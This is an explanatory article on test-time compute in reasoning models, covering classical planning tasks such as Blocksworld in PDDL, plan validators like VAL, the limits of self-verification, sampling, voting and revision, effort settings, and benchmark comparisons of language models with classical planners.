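# Test-time compute in reasoning models: what planning costs per query and how far models can check their own answers

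## Planning tasks, reasoning models and verifiers

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses to answer a query, as distinct from the computation used to train it. Since late 2024, the usual way to increase it has been to let the model write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models, and they have become good at planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. For decades, specialised search programs did this work, and early language models failed at it. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that the best recent models solve about as many hard planning tasks as the strongest of those programs.

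Someone who needs a plan can pay a reasoning model per query instead of building a planner. They then need to know what a correct plan costs and how to tell whether a plan is correct. The model can check its own answer, or something outside the model can check it. Most of the disagreement in this field is about how far self-checking can replace external checking.

### Planning tasks

A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of permitted actions and a goal. A state is a list of the facts that are currently true, and any fact not listed counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action can be taken, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. The goal is a list of facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds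 after the last one. Researchers call this basic setting classical planning. Nothing in it happens by chance, and the task description gives the full starting state.

The usual teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a single hand rearranges blocks on a table. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, gives the hand four actions: pick up a block from the table, put one down on the table, unstack one from another block, and stack one on another block. The hand can hold only one block at a time. It can take a block, or stack another on it, only if that block is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

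Take three blocks, A, B and C. At the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table and the hand is empty. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan reaches it:

| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; A and B on the table |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B; A and C on the table |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C; A on the table |
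| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A; B on C |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

Without step 2, the plan is to unstack C from A, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. This plan fails at its second action, because picking up B requires an empty hand and the hand is still holding C. It still reads plausibly, since people describing such a job often forget to mention putting things down.

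This small task, called Sussman's anomaly, has a history in the planning literature because the two halves of its goal interfere with each other. If the hand puts A on B first, B is no longer clear and cannot go onto C. If it puts B on C straight away, A ends up under two blocks.

Programs need the task in a formal language, and the standard one is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description comes in two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts and the actions, and the same file serves for every Blocksworld task. With the predicate names that *ActionReasoningBench* (2024), another test of reasoning about actions, uses for Blocksworld, picking up a block looks like this:

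```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b - block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (ontable ?b) (clear ?b))
  :effect (and (holding ?b) (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?b)) (not (ontable ?b))))
```

The task file names the objects and gives the start and the goal. For the three blocks above, its core is:

```
(:init (ontable a) (ontable b) (on c a)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
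(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

Planning programs don't use the meanings of the English words in these files. Valmeekam and colleagues also supply obfuscated tasks, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" or a random string and every other name changes in the same way. The two versions are the same task for a classical planner, but they may not be for a language model, which was trained on a great deal of text about blocks and tables.

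A classical planner is a program that takes the two files and searches for a plan. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a well-known one that searches forwards. It begins with the starting state, finds the states that the possible actions lead to, and repeats this from the states it has reached. A heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal, directs the search towards promising states. Three blocks allow only 22 states, counting those in which the hand holds a block, so a program can try them all. The heuristic becomes useful with more blocks, since ten allow about 59 million arrangements even when the hand is empty.

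In their university lecture course *Planning and Optimization*, Helmert and Röger (2025) distinguish satisficing planning, which accepts any valid plan but prefers lower-cost ones, from optimal planning, which requires a plan of minimum cost. If every action has the same cost, an optimal plan is a shortest plan. The six steps above are a shortest plan, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes one action to grasp the block and one to release it. In an example from PlanBench, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, produced a plan that was valid but not optimal. It used six steps for a four-block task that needed only four, because it moved one block to the table unnecessarily.

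In Blocksworld, finding a valid plan is much easier than finding a shortest one. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, point out that putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal towers from the bottom up always gives a valid plan. They proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in a time that grows only moderately with the number of blocks. The difficulty comes from groups of blocks that block one another, so that some block has to be moved to the table temporarily and the planner has to choose the move that frees the most others. Surprisingly, it does not come from the kind of conflict in Sussman's anomaly, a task that a simple greedy method solves in the fewest moves.

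### Reasoning models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends roughly the same amount of computation on each, so it can do very little computation if it answers a hard question immediately. With chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps first. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, which gives the model extra computation and a place to keep partial results. Researchers at Google showed in 2022 that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to make large models do this and to raise their scores on arithmetic word problems. Developers then extended the idea with reinforcement learning, using problems with checkable answers, such as a calculation with a known result or a program that has to pass tests. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes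 the chains that ended correctly more likely, without anyone having to grade the intermediate steps. Models trained this way came to write much longer chains, in which they try an approach, go back and try another.

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Within weeks, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) tested it on Blocksworld, calling it a "large reasoning model". OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary. Users paid the same rate for the hidden reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model generates while thinking, as for the visible answer. When the reasoning is hidden, users can check only the final answer. Some later models were more open. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both the chains and the training method of its R1 model in January 2025, and Corrêa and colleagues were able to read the reasoning of Google's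 Gemini models. Many providers now also let users choose how much reasoning a model does through an effort setting.

### Verifiers

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. For plans, this check can be entirely mechanical. The plan validator VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) goes through a plan one action at a time. It checks whether the action's preconditions hold in the current state and, if they do, deletes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true, turning state *s* into (*s* \ *del*) ∪ *add*. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

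The program rejects the faulty Blocksworld plan at step 2, whatever the remaining three actions are. The first action, unstacking C from A, requires C on A, C clear and the hand empty. All three facts are in the starting list, so the program deletes them and adds that the hand holds C and that A is clear. The second action, picking up B, requires B on the table, B clear and the hand empty. The first two facts are in the list, but the previous action deleted the third. Other plans fail only at the end. If the correct plan stops after step 4, every action in it can be executed, but A is not on B.

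VAL can report only that the plan failed, name the action that failed, or add advice on what would have to be true for that action to work. Here the advice would be to make the hand empty at step 2. Howey and colleagues note that the advice does not include which action would do this.

Verifiers make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose a model writes 100 plans, of which 60 are correct, and a verifier accepts 54 of the correct plans and 10 of the wrong ones. Its false rejection rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%, and its false acceptance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer, and a complete one never rejects a correct answer. Either property is worthless alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound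 and one that accepts everything is complete. (Planning researchers use the same words of planners. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever there is one. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model guarantees neither, which is why they ran every plan through VAL.)

A validator is sound only relative to a stated specification. If the PDDL files leave out that block C is fragile, a sound validator will accept a plan that breaks it. The program may also contain mistakes, so its soundness has to be established. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL, as it then stood, could accept invalid plans and reject valid ones. It could confuse two facts whose object names ran together into the same letters. For example, it could treat a relation between OA and OB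 as one between O and AOB, and the researchers used this fault to construct invalid plans that it accepted. It also sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions. Neither fault had shown up on the standard competition tasks, and such odd cases hardly threaten results on ordinary Blocksworld tasks. Abdulaziz and Lammich's own validator comes with a computer-checked proof that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan is valid, though the proof does not cover the code that reads the files.

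The other distinction is who checks the answer. In self-verification, a model judges the correctness of its own answer. An external verifier is anything other than the model that produced the answer, such as a plan validator, a proof checker, a test suite or a different model. An external verifier is not necessarily sound, and a second language model usually has no guarantee of soundness. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared the two arrangements. In one, GPT-4 proposed a plan and was then asked in a separate query whether the plan was correct. If it found fault, its criticism went into the next prompt and the cycle repeated. In the other, the plan validator VAL judged the plans instead.

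Much of the hope for self-verification rests on an old argument from complexity theory that checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Graph colouring is a standard example. In the three-colour version, each point of a network must be given one of three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Fifty points allow 3⁵⁰ colourings, about 7 × 10²³, and on the hardest networks every known algorithm takes time that grows exponentially with the number of points. A program can check a proposed colouring by comparing the colours at the two ends of each link, and fifty points have at most 1,225 links. Stechly and colleagues wrote this check as a single loop in Python.

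Checking a plan is not always much easier than finding one. In Blocksworld, for example, finding a valid plan is easy. For classical planning in general, Helmert and Röger present the proof that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as graph colouring and, most researchers believe, harder. A task with *n* true-or-false facts can have 2ⁿ states, and even its shortest plan may pass through a large part of them, so checking the whole plan can take a long time even though each step is quick to check. Checking the steps also confirms only that the plan is valid. To confirm that no shorter plan exists, a program has to search again.

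More importantly, the argument compares the number of steps that two procedures need and assumes that a machine carries out each step correctly. A language model asked whether a plan is valid does not run VAL's loop. Stechly and colleagues argue that if such models mostly retrieve text resembling their training data, the complexity of a task should have little bearing on how well they perform, and checking need not be easier for them than solving. A reasoning model, however, can work through the validator's procedure in prose by writing out the state after every action. Whether it does so, and how accurately, is an empirical question that complexity theory cannot settle. Even a low error rate matters, because a model that judges each precondition correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get through a plan with 100 preconditions without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

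## How extra computation is spent on a single question

A model's weights stay fixed after training, so in practice extra computation on a question means more generated text. The model can write one longer chain of reasoning, write many separate chains, revise its answer, or build a chain piece by piece while a second model scores each piece. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds context scaling, which means putting more material into the prompt.

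Spending extra computation on a question is an idea slightly older than reasoning models. In 2024, Snell, Lee, Xu and Kumar argued that well-allocated test-time computation can improve reasoning more than a larger model would, and that the best method depends on how hard the question is. They worked with conventional models, which had not learned to write long chains of thought. Reasoning models now write them by default, and the other methods are mostly used in combination with them.

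### One longer chain

The model uses extra computation by writing more text before it gives a single answer. This helps most when each step depends on the one before. For example, a puzzle might have ten yes-or-no decisions, each of which follows from the last, so the model needs ten steps to work them out. If it writes too little to do that, it has to guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. Writing more also gives the model room to notice a mistake and go back.

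Researchers can measure how much longer the chain must be for a larger problem. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. The tasks were adding *n* numbers, checking whether *n* brackets are properly nested, deciding whether a string of *n* binary digits contains an even number of ones, and finding the element at a given position in a list of *n*. Each model attempted 100 random instances of each task at every size, up to *n* = 500.

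The average length of a correct answer grew roughly in proportion to *n*ᵅ, where *n* is the size of the problem and α lay between 0.41 and 0.89. Doubling the size of the problem therefore made a correct answer about 33% to 85% longer. This is less than one might expect, because the ordinary procedures for adding, matching brackets and counting ones take twice as many steps when the problem doubles in size. Laber and colleagues suggest that tokens don't correspond neatly to computational steps. A model may add several numbers at once without writing down the intermediate sums.

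The extra tokens did not keep accuracy from falling. The chance of a correct answer followed

*P*(*n*) = *P*∞ + (*P*₀ − *P*∞) exp(−*n*/ν),

where *P*₀ is the chance for very small problems, *P*∞ is the level it eventually falls to, and ν sets how quickly it falls. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 363 for the largest. A constant risk of error per number would produce this kind of curve. Read that way, the smallest model slips on about 4% of the numbers and the largest on about 0.3%. The larger models could therefore handle larger problems, but their correct answers were not systematically shorter. These are small models by current standards, and the length figures cover only the problems they solved.

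Recent models show no common pattern in how much they write as problems get harder. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems of increasing depth. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini stayed below 20,000 output tokens at every depth and wrote only slightly more on the deeper problems. Kimi K2.6 wrote the most at a depth of about 16 and less on deeper problems. Qwen3.6-27B peaked at depths of 8 to 10, then fell back to about 40,000 tokens, although its budget allowed 82,000. Only Qwen3.5 kept writing more up to the deepest problems, and the extra text did not necessarily improve its derivations.

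If a model's chain of thought stops getting longer as problems get harder, the method may have reached its limit. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models on eight kinds of problem. On calendar planning, where the model has to find a meeting slot that respects time zones, priorities and other constraints, the reasoning models wrote more as the problems got harder and held their accuracy fairly well. On the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of points, token use levelled off at about the sixth difficulty level, while accuracy dropped quickly.

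The length of a reasoning chain is a poor guide to the quality of the answer. On the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within three percentage points of each other, though R1 used at least five times as many tokens. Within a single model, an unusually long chain sometimes meant that the model was struggling. Hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this doesn't show that length causes errors.

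### Many samples in parallel

Here the same question goes in *k* times and *k* separate answers come out. If each has a chance *p* of being correct, and the attempts are independent, then all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* = 0.2 of being correct, sixteen attempts will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time. At *p* = 0.01, it takes 299 attempts to reach a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, and at *p* = 0 no number of attempts is enough.

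The formula applies to one question and can mislead when *p* is an average over a whole test. If a model solves half the questions 40% of the time and the other half never, its average is 20%, but no amount of sampling will take it past 50%. Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a conventional OpenAI model from 2024, up to 256 parallel attempts or up to 32 rounds of revision, and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. On easy travelling salesman problems, its score rose from 42% to 95%. If it had a 42% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, ten independent attempts would have been enough for more than 99%, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others. The extra attempts did not significantly improve its score on the hard set.

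Counting a question as solved when any sample is correct assumes a perfect verifier that can pick out the correct one. Without such a verifier, the usual method is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing it, so the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

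Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.2, one particular wrong answer has probability 0.3, and the remaining half is spread over many different wrong answers that hardly ever repeat. The two numbers of interest then move in opposite directions:

| Samples | At least one is correct | The correct answer wins the vote outright |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | 97% | 23% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 7% |
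| 400 | almost 100% | 0.2% |

With sixteen samples, the wrong answer wins about 65% of the time and the two tie about 12% of the time. The correct answer is almost certainly among the samples, but the vote usually discards it. If the probabilities were reversed, with 0.3 for the correct answer and 0.2 for its rival, the same procedure would converge on the right answer. Voting is good at removing random slips, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gets the question right.

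Voting works best when correct answers match, as they do when the answer is a single number. But a planning task often has many valid plans, so ten samples might contain ten different correct ones, which would get one vote each.

The difficulty is then choosing among the candidates. For a planning task in PDDL, a validator can check all sixteen and return one that works. Choosing is harder when the user wants the best possible answer. For the travelling salesman problem, Balachandran and colleagues had to compute exact solutions in advance to score the answers.

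Their results also show how a perfect verifier can make a model look better than it is. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's best-of-five score came within 3.5 percentage points of the best reasoning model's average score. But each question is multiple choice with four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, and the perfect verifier would count every one of those cases as a success.

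### Repeated revision

In revision, the model receives the question, an earlier answer and some criticism of that answer, then writes a new answer. The user can repeat this as often as they like, but the results depend on the critic.

Balachandran and colleagues tested revision with a critic that knew the correct answer. The critic was the same model that had produced the original answer, and they asked it to comment without revealing the correct one. They started a new round only when the current answer was wrong. The experiment therefore measures how well a model uses good feedback, and gives little evidence about whether it can find its own mistakes. On easy travelling salesman problems, GPT-4o gained more from revision than from the same number of parallel samples. On the AIME questions it gained more from parallel samples, possibly because useful criticism of a mathematical argument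 is harder to write. OpenAI's o1 gained more from revision with this critic than from parallel sampling with a perfect verifier.

A user normally has no critic who knows the answer, so a revision may also spoil a correct one. Suppose each round repairs a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *b*. If the accuracy is *a* before a round, then afterwards it is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

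and repeated rounds bring it towards *f*/(*f* + *b*), wherever it began. A model that starts at 60%, repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones will approach 67%. If it spoils 20% instead, it will sink towards 50%, and each extra round costs money and makes the answers worse. A sound and complete verifier that stops the loop at the first correct answer brings *b* down to zero. Accuracy can then only rise.

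Laber and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether a fixed number of tokens helps more in one sequence or in several parallel ones. The examples above suggest why a general answer is hard to find. Sequential work suits problems whose steps build on one another, while a fresh sample is more useful when the model has started with a bad approach.

### Search guided by a scoring model

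The simplest search of this kind is called best-of-*N*. The model writes *N* complete answers, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The scoring model is usually a language model trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect to estimate how likely a new solution is to be right. This method can select a correct answer that would lose a vote, because the highest-scoring answer is chosen even if it appears only once.

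The program can also use the scores before any chain is finished. The model writes several possible next steps, the scoring model rates each unfinished chain, and the program extends only the most promising ones. If it keeps four chains and tries four continuations of each for ten rounds, it generates and scores at most 160 steps. Following four continuations at every point would instead lead to 4¹⁰ chains, slightly more than a million. Balachandran and colleagues list earlier projects that organised reasoning this way, using breadth-first, depth-first or Monte Carlo tree search.

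The score works much like the heuristic in a classical planner, since both estimate whether an unfinished attempt is worth continuing. A planner such as Fast Downward applies actions exactly, so a poor heuristic wastes time but doesn't make the planner accept an invalid plan. A language model's next step, however, may itself be wrong, and if the scoring model misses the error, the search can spend its whole budget on a bad branch.

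More samples don't necessarily prevent errors. Best-of-*N* picks the highest-scoring answer, and a larger *N* raises the chance of including a wrong answer that the scoring model rates above every correct one. Voting fails when a wrong answer is common, whereas search can fail on a rare wrong answer if the scoring model rates it highly enough.

### What verification adds as the budget grows

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect verification to matter more at larger compute budgets. Its "verifier-free" methods train a model to copy successful reasoning, such as chains from a stronger model or a search program, and do not include majority voting. The verifier-based methods use information about whether answers are correct, either as the reward in reinforcement learning or to train a verifier that chooses among samples.

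In the proof, the model has a budget of *H* tokens per question and a training set of *n* problems. A chain scores nothing until it reaches a correct solution, then earns one point for each token left in the budget, so earlier solutions score higher. The proof assumes two things about the starting model. The first, heterogeneity, is that it solves the same problem in noticeably different ways, some short and some long and roundabout. The second, anti-concentration, is that a reasonable share of its chains score well above its own average, so there are better chains for training to find.

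Under these conditions, copying is an inefficient way to learn because the model has to imitate all the variety in its examples, including detours, when it only needs to tell better chains from worse ones and produce more of the better ones. If the training set grows in proportion to the budget *H*, there is a proven gap in score between a verifier-based algorithm and the best that any copying method can guarantee. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this gap grows at least as fast as √*H*, so quadrupling the budget at least doubles it. Experiments on mathematics problems were consistent with this result.

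The theorem does not imply that the gap in the percentage of questions solved keeps widening, because the highest possible score also grows with *H*. The argument also no longer holds if either assumption fails, as would happen with a model that solves each problem in nearly the same way every time. And the theorem is largely about training. A reasoning model that learned from automatically checked answers counts as verifier-based even if nothing checks its work when a user asks a question. The voting example is more informative about whether the user needs a verifier at that point.

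### How effort settings are built

Most users choose an effort setting rather than one of these methods, and the setting mainly controls the length of the chain. Providers give their settings similar names, but Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that the underlying mechanisms differ and that developers disclose some of them only in part.

In OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the user's question, contains a line that sets the reasoning effort with the keyword low, medium or high. OpenAI trained the models to follow this line but has not published the details. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes two ways developers typically do this. They can show the model example answers of the desired length next to each keyword, or vary the penalty for long answers during reinforcement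 learning according to the keyword in the prompt. The same line would have little reliable effect on a model without such training.

A cruder method is to cut the reasoning off. With Alibaba's Qwen3, the software can stop the chain when it reaches a token budget, insert an instruction to stop thinking, and have the model answer from the reasoning so far. According to Raschka, Qwen3's developers did not train this ability explicitly, and it appeared after they trained the model on examples with and without reasoning. To train Nemotron 3 Ultra to answer from incomplete reasoning, Nvidia cut reasoning chains at random points and kept the original final answers.

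Other developers build the limit into the reward. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained separate specialist versions with different length penalties and context limits, then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), their own report, states that the Max mode, which has a longer context and weaker penalties, beats the High mode on the hardest tasks.

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a token budget for each problem. Raschka reports that on simple checkable tasks, a correct answer within the budget earns 1, a wrong answer within it earns 0, and any answer that exceeds it earns −1. This scoring strongly favors finishing within the budget, even with a wrong answer. Moonshot trained nine specialist models this way, one for each combination of three effort levels and three domains, and combined them into one model.

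Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling, charges for every token. It puts a number for the desired effort into the system message during reinforcement learning and adjusts the cost per token to match. The company has not published the formula, but Raschka suggests that the reward is probably something like

reward = correctness − λ(*e*) × number of tokens,

where *e* is the effort and λ(*e*) gets smaller as the effort rises. To take invented figures, suppose λ is one millionth at high effort and one fifty-thousandth at low effort. Another 10,000 tokens then cost 0.01 or 0.2. They are worth writing at high effort if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than one percentage point, and at low effort only if they raise it by more than twenty. Inkling's scale runs from 0 to just below 1, with presets at 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for high.

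A user would need to know how hard a question is before choosing a fixed number of tokens for it. Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to use a chosen fraction of their current average length for each question. A setting of one half could then mean a few hundred tokens on an easy question and many thousands on a difficult one.

None of these recipes ensures that a higher setting does at least as well as a lower one on every question. Training optimizes the average reward over many problems, and Sun and colleagues found that models at higher effort sometimes failed tasks they had solved at lower effort. Thinking Machines warns in *Thinking effort*, its documentation for Inkling, that a larger value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response in each case.

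### Beyond the computation used in training

Training also affects how much extra computation remains useful. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) separates two cases that most discussions treat as one. Suppose a developer trains a model with chains of at most 100,000 tokens. Longer chains may improve its answers only up to that length, or they may still bring improvements at a million tokens, although the model was never trained at that length. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation. The same question arises for other trained methods, such as using a team of agents larger than any in training.

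Tillman defines a threshold *N* such that 99% of all training computation went to tasks that used no more than *N* each. A single very long training task would distort a definition based on the maximum, since a model learns little from one example. Extrapolation means that the same method keeps improving beyond *N*. Its ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which improvement stops. Its slope is the gain beyond *N* divided by the gain that the trend below *N* predicts. If performance is 60% at *N*, the earlier trend predicts 70% at ten times *N*, and the model reaches 65%, the slope at that point is 0.5.

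Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained little from reasoning for longer than they had in training, and that developers began to master this kind of extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily test this because they don't know how much computation a developer used on each training task. If a model extrapolates well, a test that stops at *N* will understate its abilities, and the evaluator may have to spend many times more on each task to find out by how much.

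## How well reasoning models plan

### PlanBench and o1

Since 2022, the PlanBench team has tested each new generation of language models on the same 600 Blocksworld tasks. The tasks are small, with three to five blocks and solutions of 2 to 16 steps. Even five blocks allow only 866 states. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ten conventional models on these tasks. The best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%, and GPT-4 solved about 35%. When the names in the tasks were obfuscated, no model reached 5%.

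Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key for translating every strange name back into its ordinary one, but this barely helped, and GPT-4 still solved only about 10% of the disguised problems. Language models translate well, so a model with a working method for Blocksworld should have recovered most of its usual score.

About a week after its release, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones. It also solved 37.3% of a fresh version that used random strings for names, in case the earlier disguise was in the training data. These scores were far above those of any earlier model, but o1-preview did much worse on larger tasks. On 110 ordinary tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, it solved 23.6%, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. A model could have solved all 110 by putting every block on the table and rebuilding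 from the bottom without mistakes. The preview's token use levelled off on the longer problems, so its reasoning may have been capped. If so, the score understates what the method could do.

Models from early 2025 planned better than earlier ones but still much worse than a classical planner. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine of them 93 problems from five domains of past planning competitions. The full o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode tied for the best score among them, solving 63.4%. Fast Downward, a classical planner given ten minutes per problem, failed on two problems in Tidybot, a household cleaning domain. All the language models struggled there and in Barman, where a robot bartender must keep track of which glasses are clean and what its hands are holding. They did much better in the domains with lifts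 and blocks. Because the problems had been published, some of them 25 years ago, Goebel and Zips could not tell how much of that success was recall.

### The competition tasks

Corrêa and colleagues designed their study to avoid that doubt. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, in the same size ranges as the competition's test set. Blocksworld tasks went up to 477 blocks. The team posted the study in November 2025 and revised it in 2026 to add newer models.

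Each model received the two PDDL files, a solved example from each of two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL checked every plan, and valid plans counted regardless of length. Three classical planners served as baselines, each with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They were LAMA, the usual comparison in studies of language models, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's agile and satisficing tracks.

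The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. For the two language models, the second number is the result after the researchers replaced every name with a random string. The renaming does not affect the planners' results.

| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 → 12 | 34 → 31 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 → 33 | 44 → 40 |
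| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 → 3 | 25 → 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 → 28 | 36 → 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 → 10 | 16 → 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 → 7 | 15 → 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 → 38 | 45 → 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 → 21 | 30 → 34 |
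| All 360 tasks | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 → 152 | 245 → 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, 11 more than the best planner. GPT-5 solved 205, matching the planner LAMA. Among OpenAI's earlier models, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

A lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that Gemini is the better planner. Each model had a single attempt, and results can shift by a few tasks for no obvious reason. For example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 Blocksworld tasks with ordinary names and 39 with random strings. The planners also have different strengths, so running all three on every task would have solved at least 253, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. It is safer to conclude that the best language model was about as good as a strong planner, which is remarkable for a system not built for planning.

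Results vary widely between domains. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way route, picks up single-use spanners, and tightens the nuts at the far end. The sensible plan is to pick up every spanner on the way. Many planning heuristics don't lead to this plan because they estimate distances in a simplified task where nothing gets used up, so one spanner seems enough for all the nuts. LAMA solved 15 of the 45 Spanner tasks, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all of them. Corrêa and colleagues observe that language models do especially well where the plan repeats a simple pattern.

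In Rovers, several vehicles have to divide up the work of collecting samples, taking pictures and sending back data from many places. Gemini solved 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Gemini's nine failures in Miconic are harder to explain, because a lift can always carry its passengers one at a time and the planners solved every task. Gemini probably had difficulty keeping an accurate record through hundreds of steps.

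Even so, the models could write much longer valid plans than their predecessors. Several had more than 200 steps, and one that GPT-5 wrote for Miconic had 1,729. LAMA's longest plan in that domain had 1,438 steps, so its plan for the same task was at least 291 steps shorter than GPT-5's.

### Whether the models plan or recall

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, made the best-known argument that language models cannot plan. He argued that they do "universal approximate retrieval", piecing together likely text from what they saw in training. On this view, GPT-4's score of about 30% in Blocksworld came from a larger store of examples and did not show that it could plan. His main evidence was that GPT-4's score collapsed when the problems were obfuscated with new names, which make similar text harder to find.

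Kambhampati also thought that people had judged plans too generously. A language model can produce a lot of general knowledge about weddings or trips, which readers can easily mistake for a plan that someone could carry out. The hard part is combining the steps so that none undermines another. In several of the successes he examined, either the task had no such conflicts or a human resolved them.

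On the competition tasks, the models had no help, and the plan validator VAL gave no credit for general knowledge. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a drop of 5.7% from 245. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and DeepSeek's R1 solved 41% fewer, so dependence on familiar words varies a lot between models. Gemini used more computation on the obfuscated tasks, writing substantially longer reasoning and sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

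Random names don't hide a puzzle's structure. A puzzle about pushing things around a grid still resembles Sokoban, for example. Gemini's reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, so it could have used strategies it remembered from training. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If its performance depended mainly on recognising the domain, its score should have fallen much further in these four. It fell from 141 tasks to 134, a loss of 5%, compared with 7% in the domains it recognised. Gemini might have recognised a domain without writing this down, but the similar losses are still hard to explain by recall alone.

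*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the same record differently, taking the drops under obfuscation as confirmation that recent progress rests on "world-knowledge exploitation rather than symbolic search". This interpretation is reasonable for R1's results but goes too far for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because a drop shows that meaningful names help a model, not that the model has nothing else to rely on.

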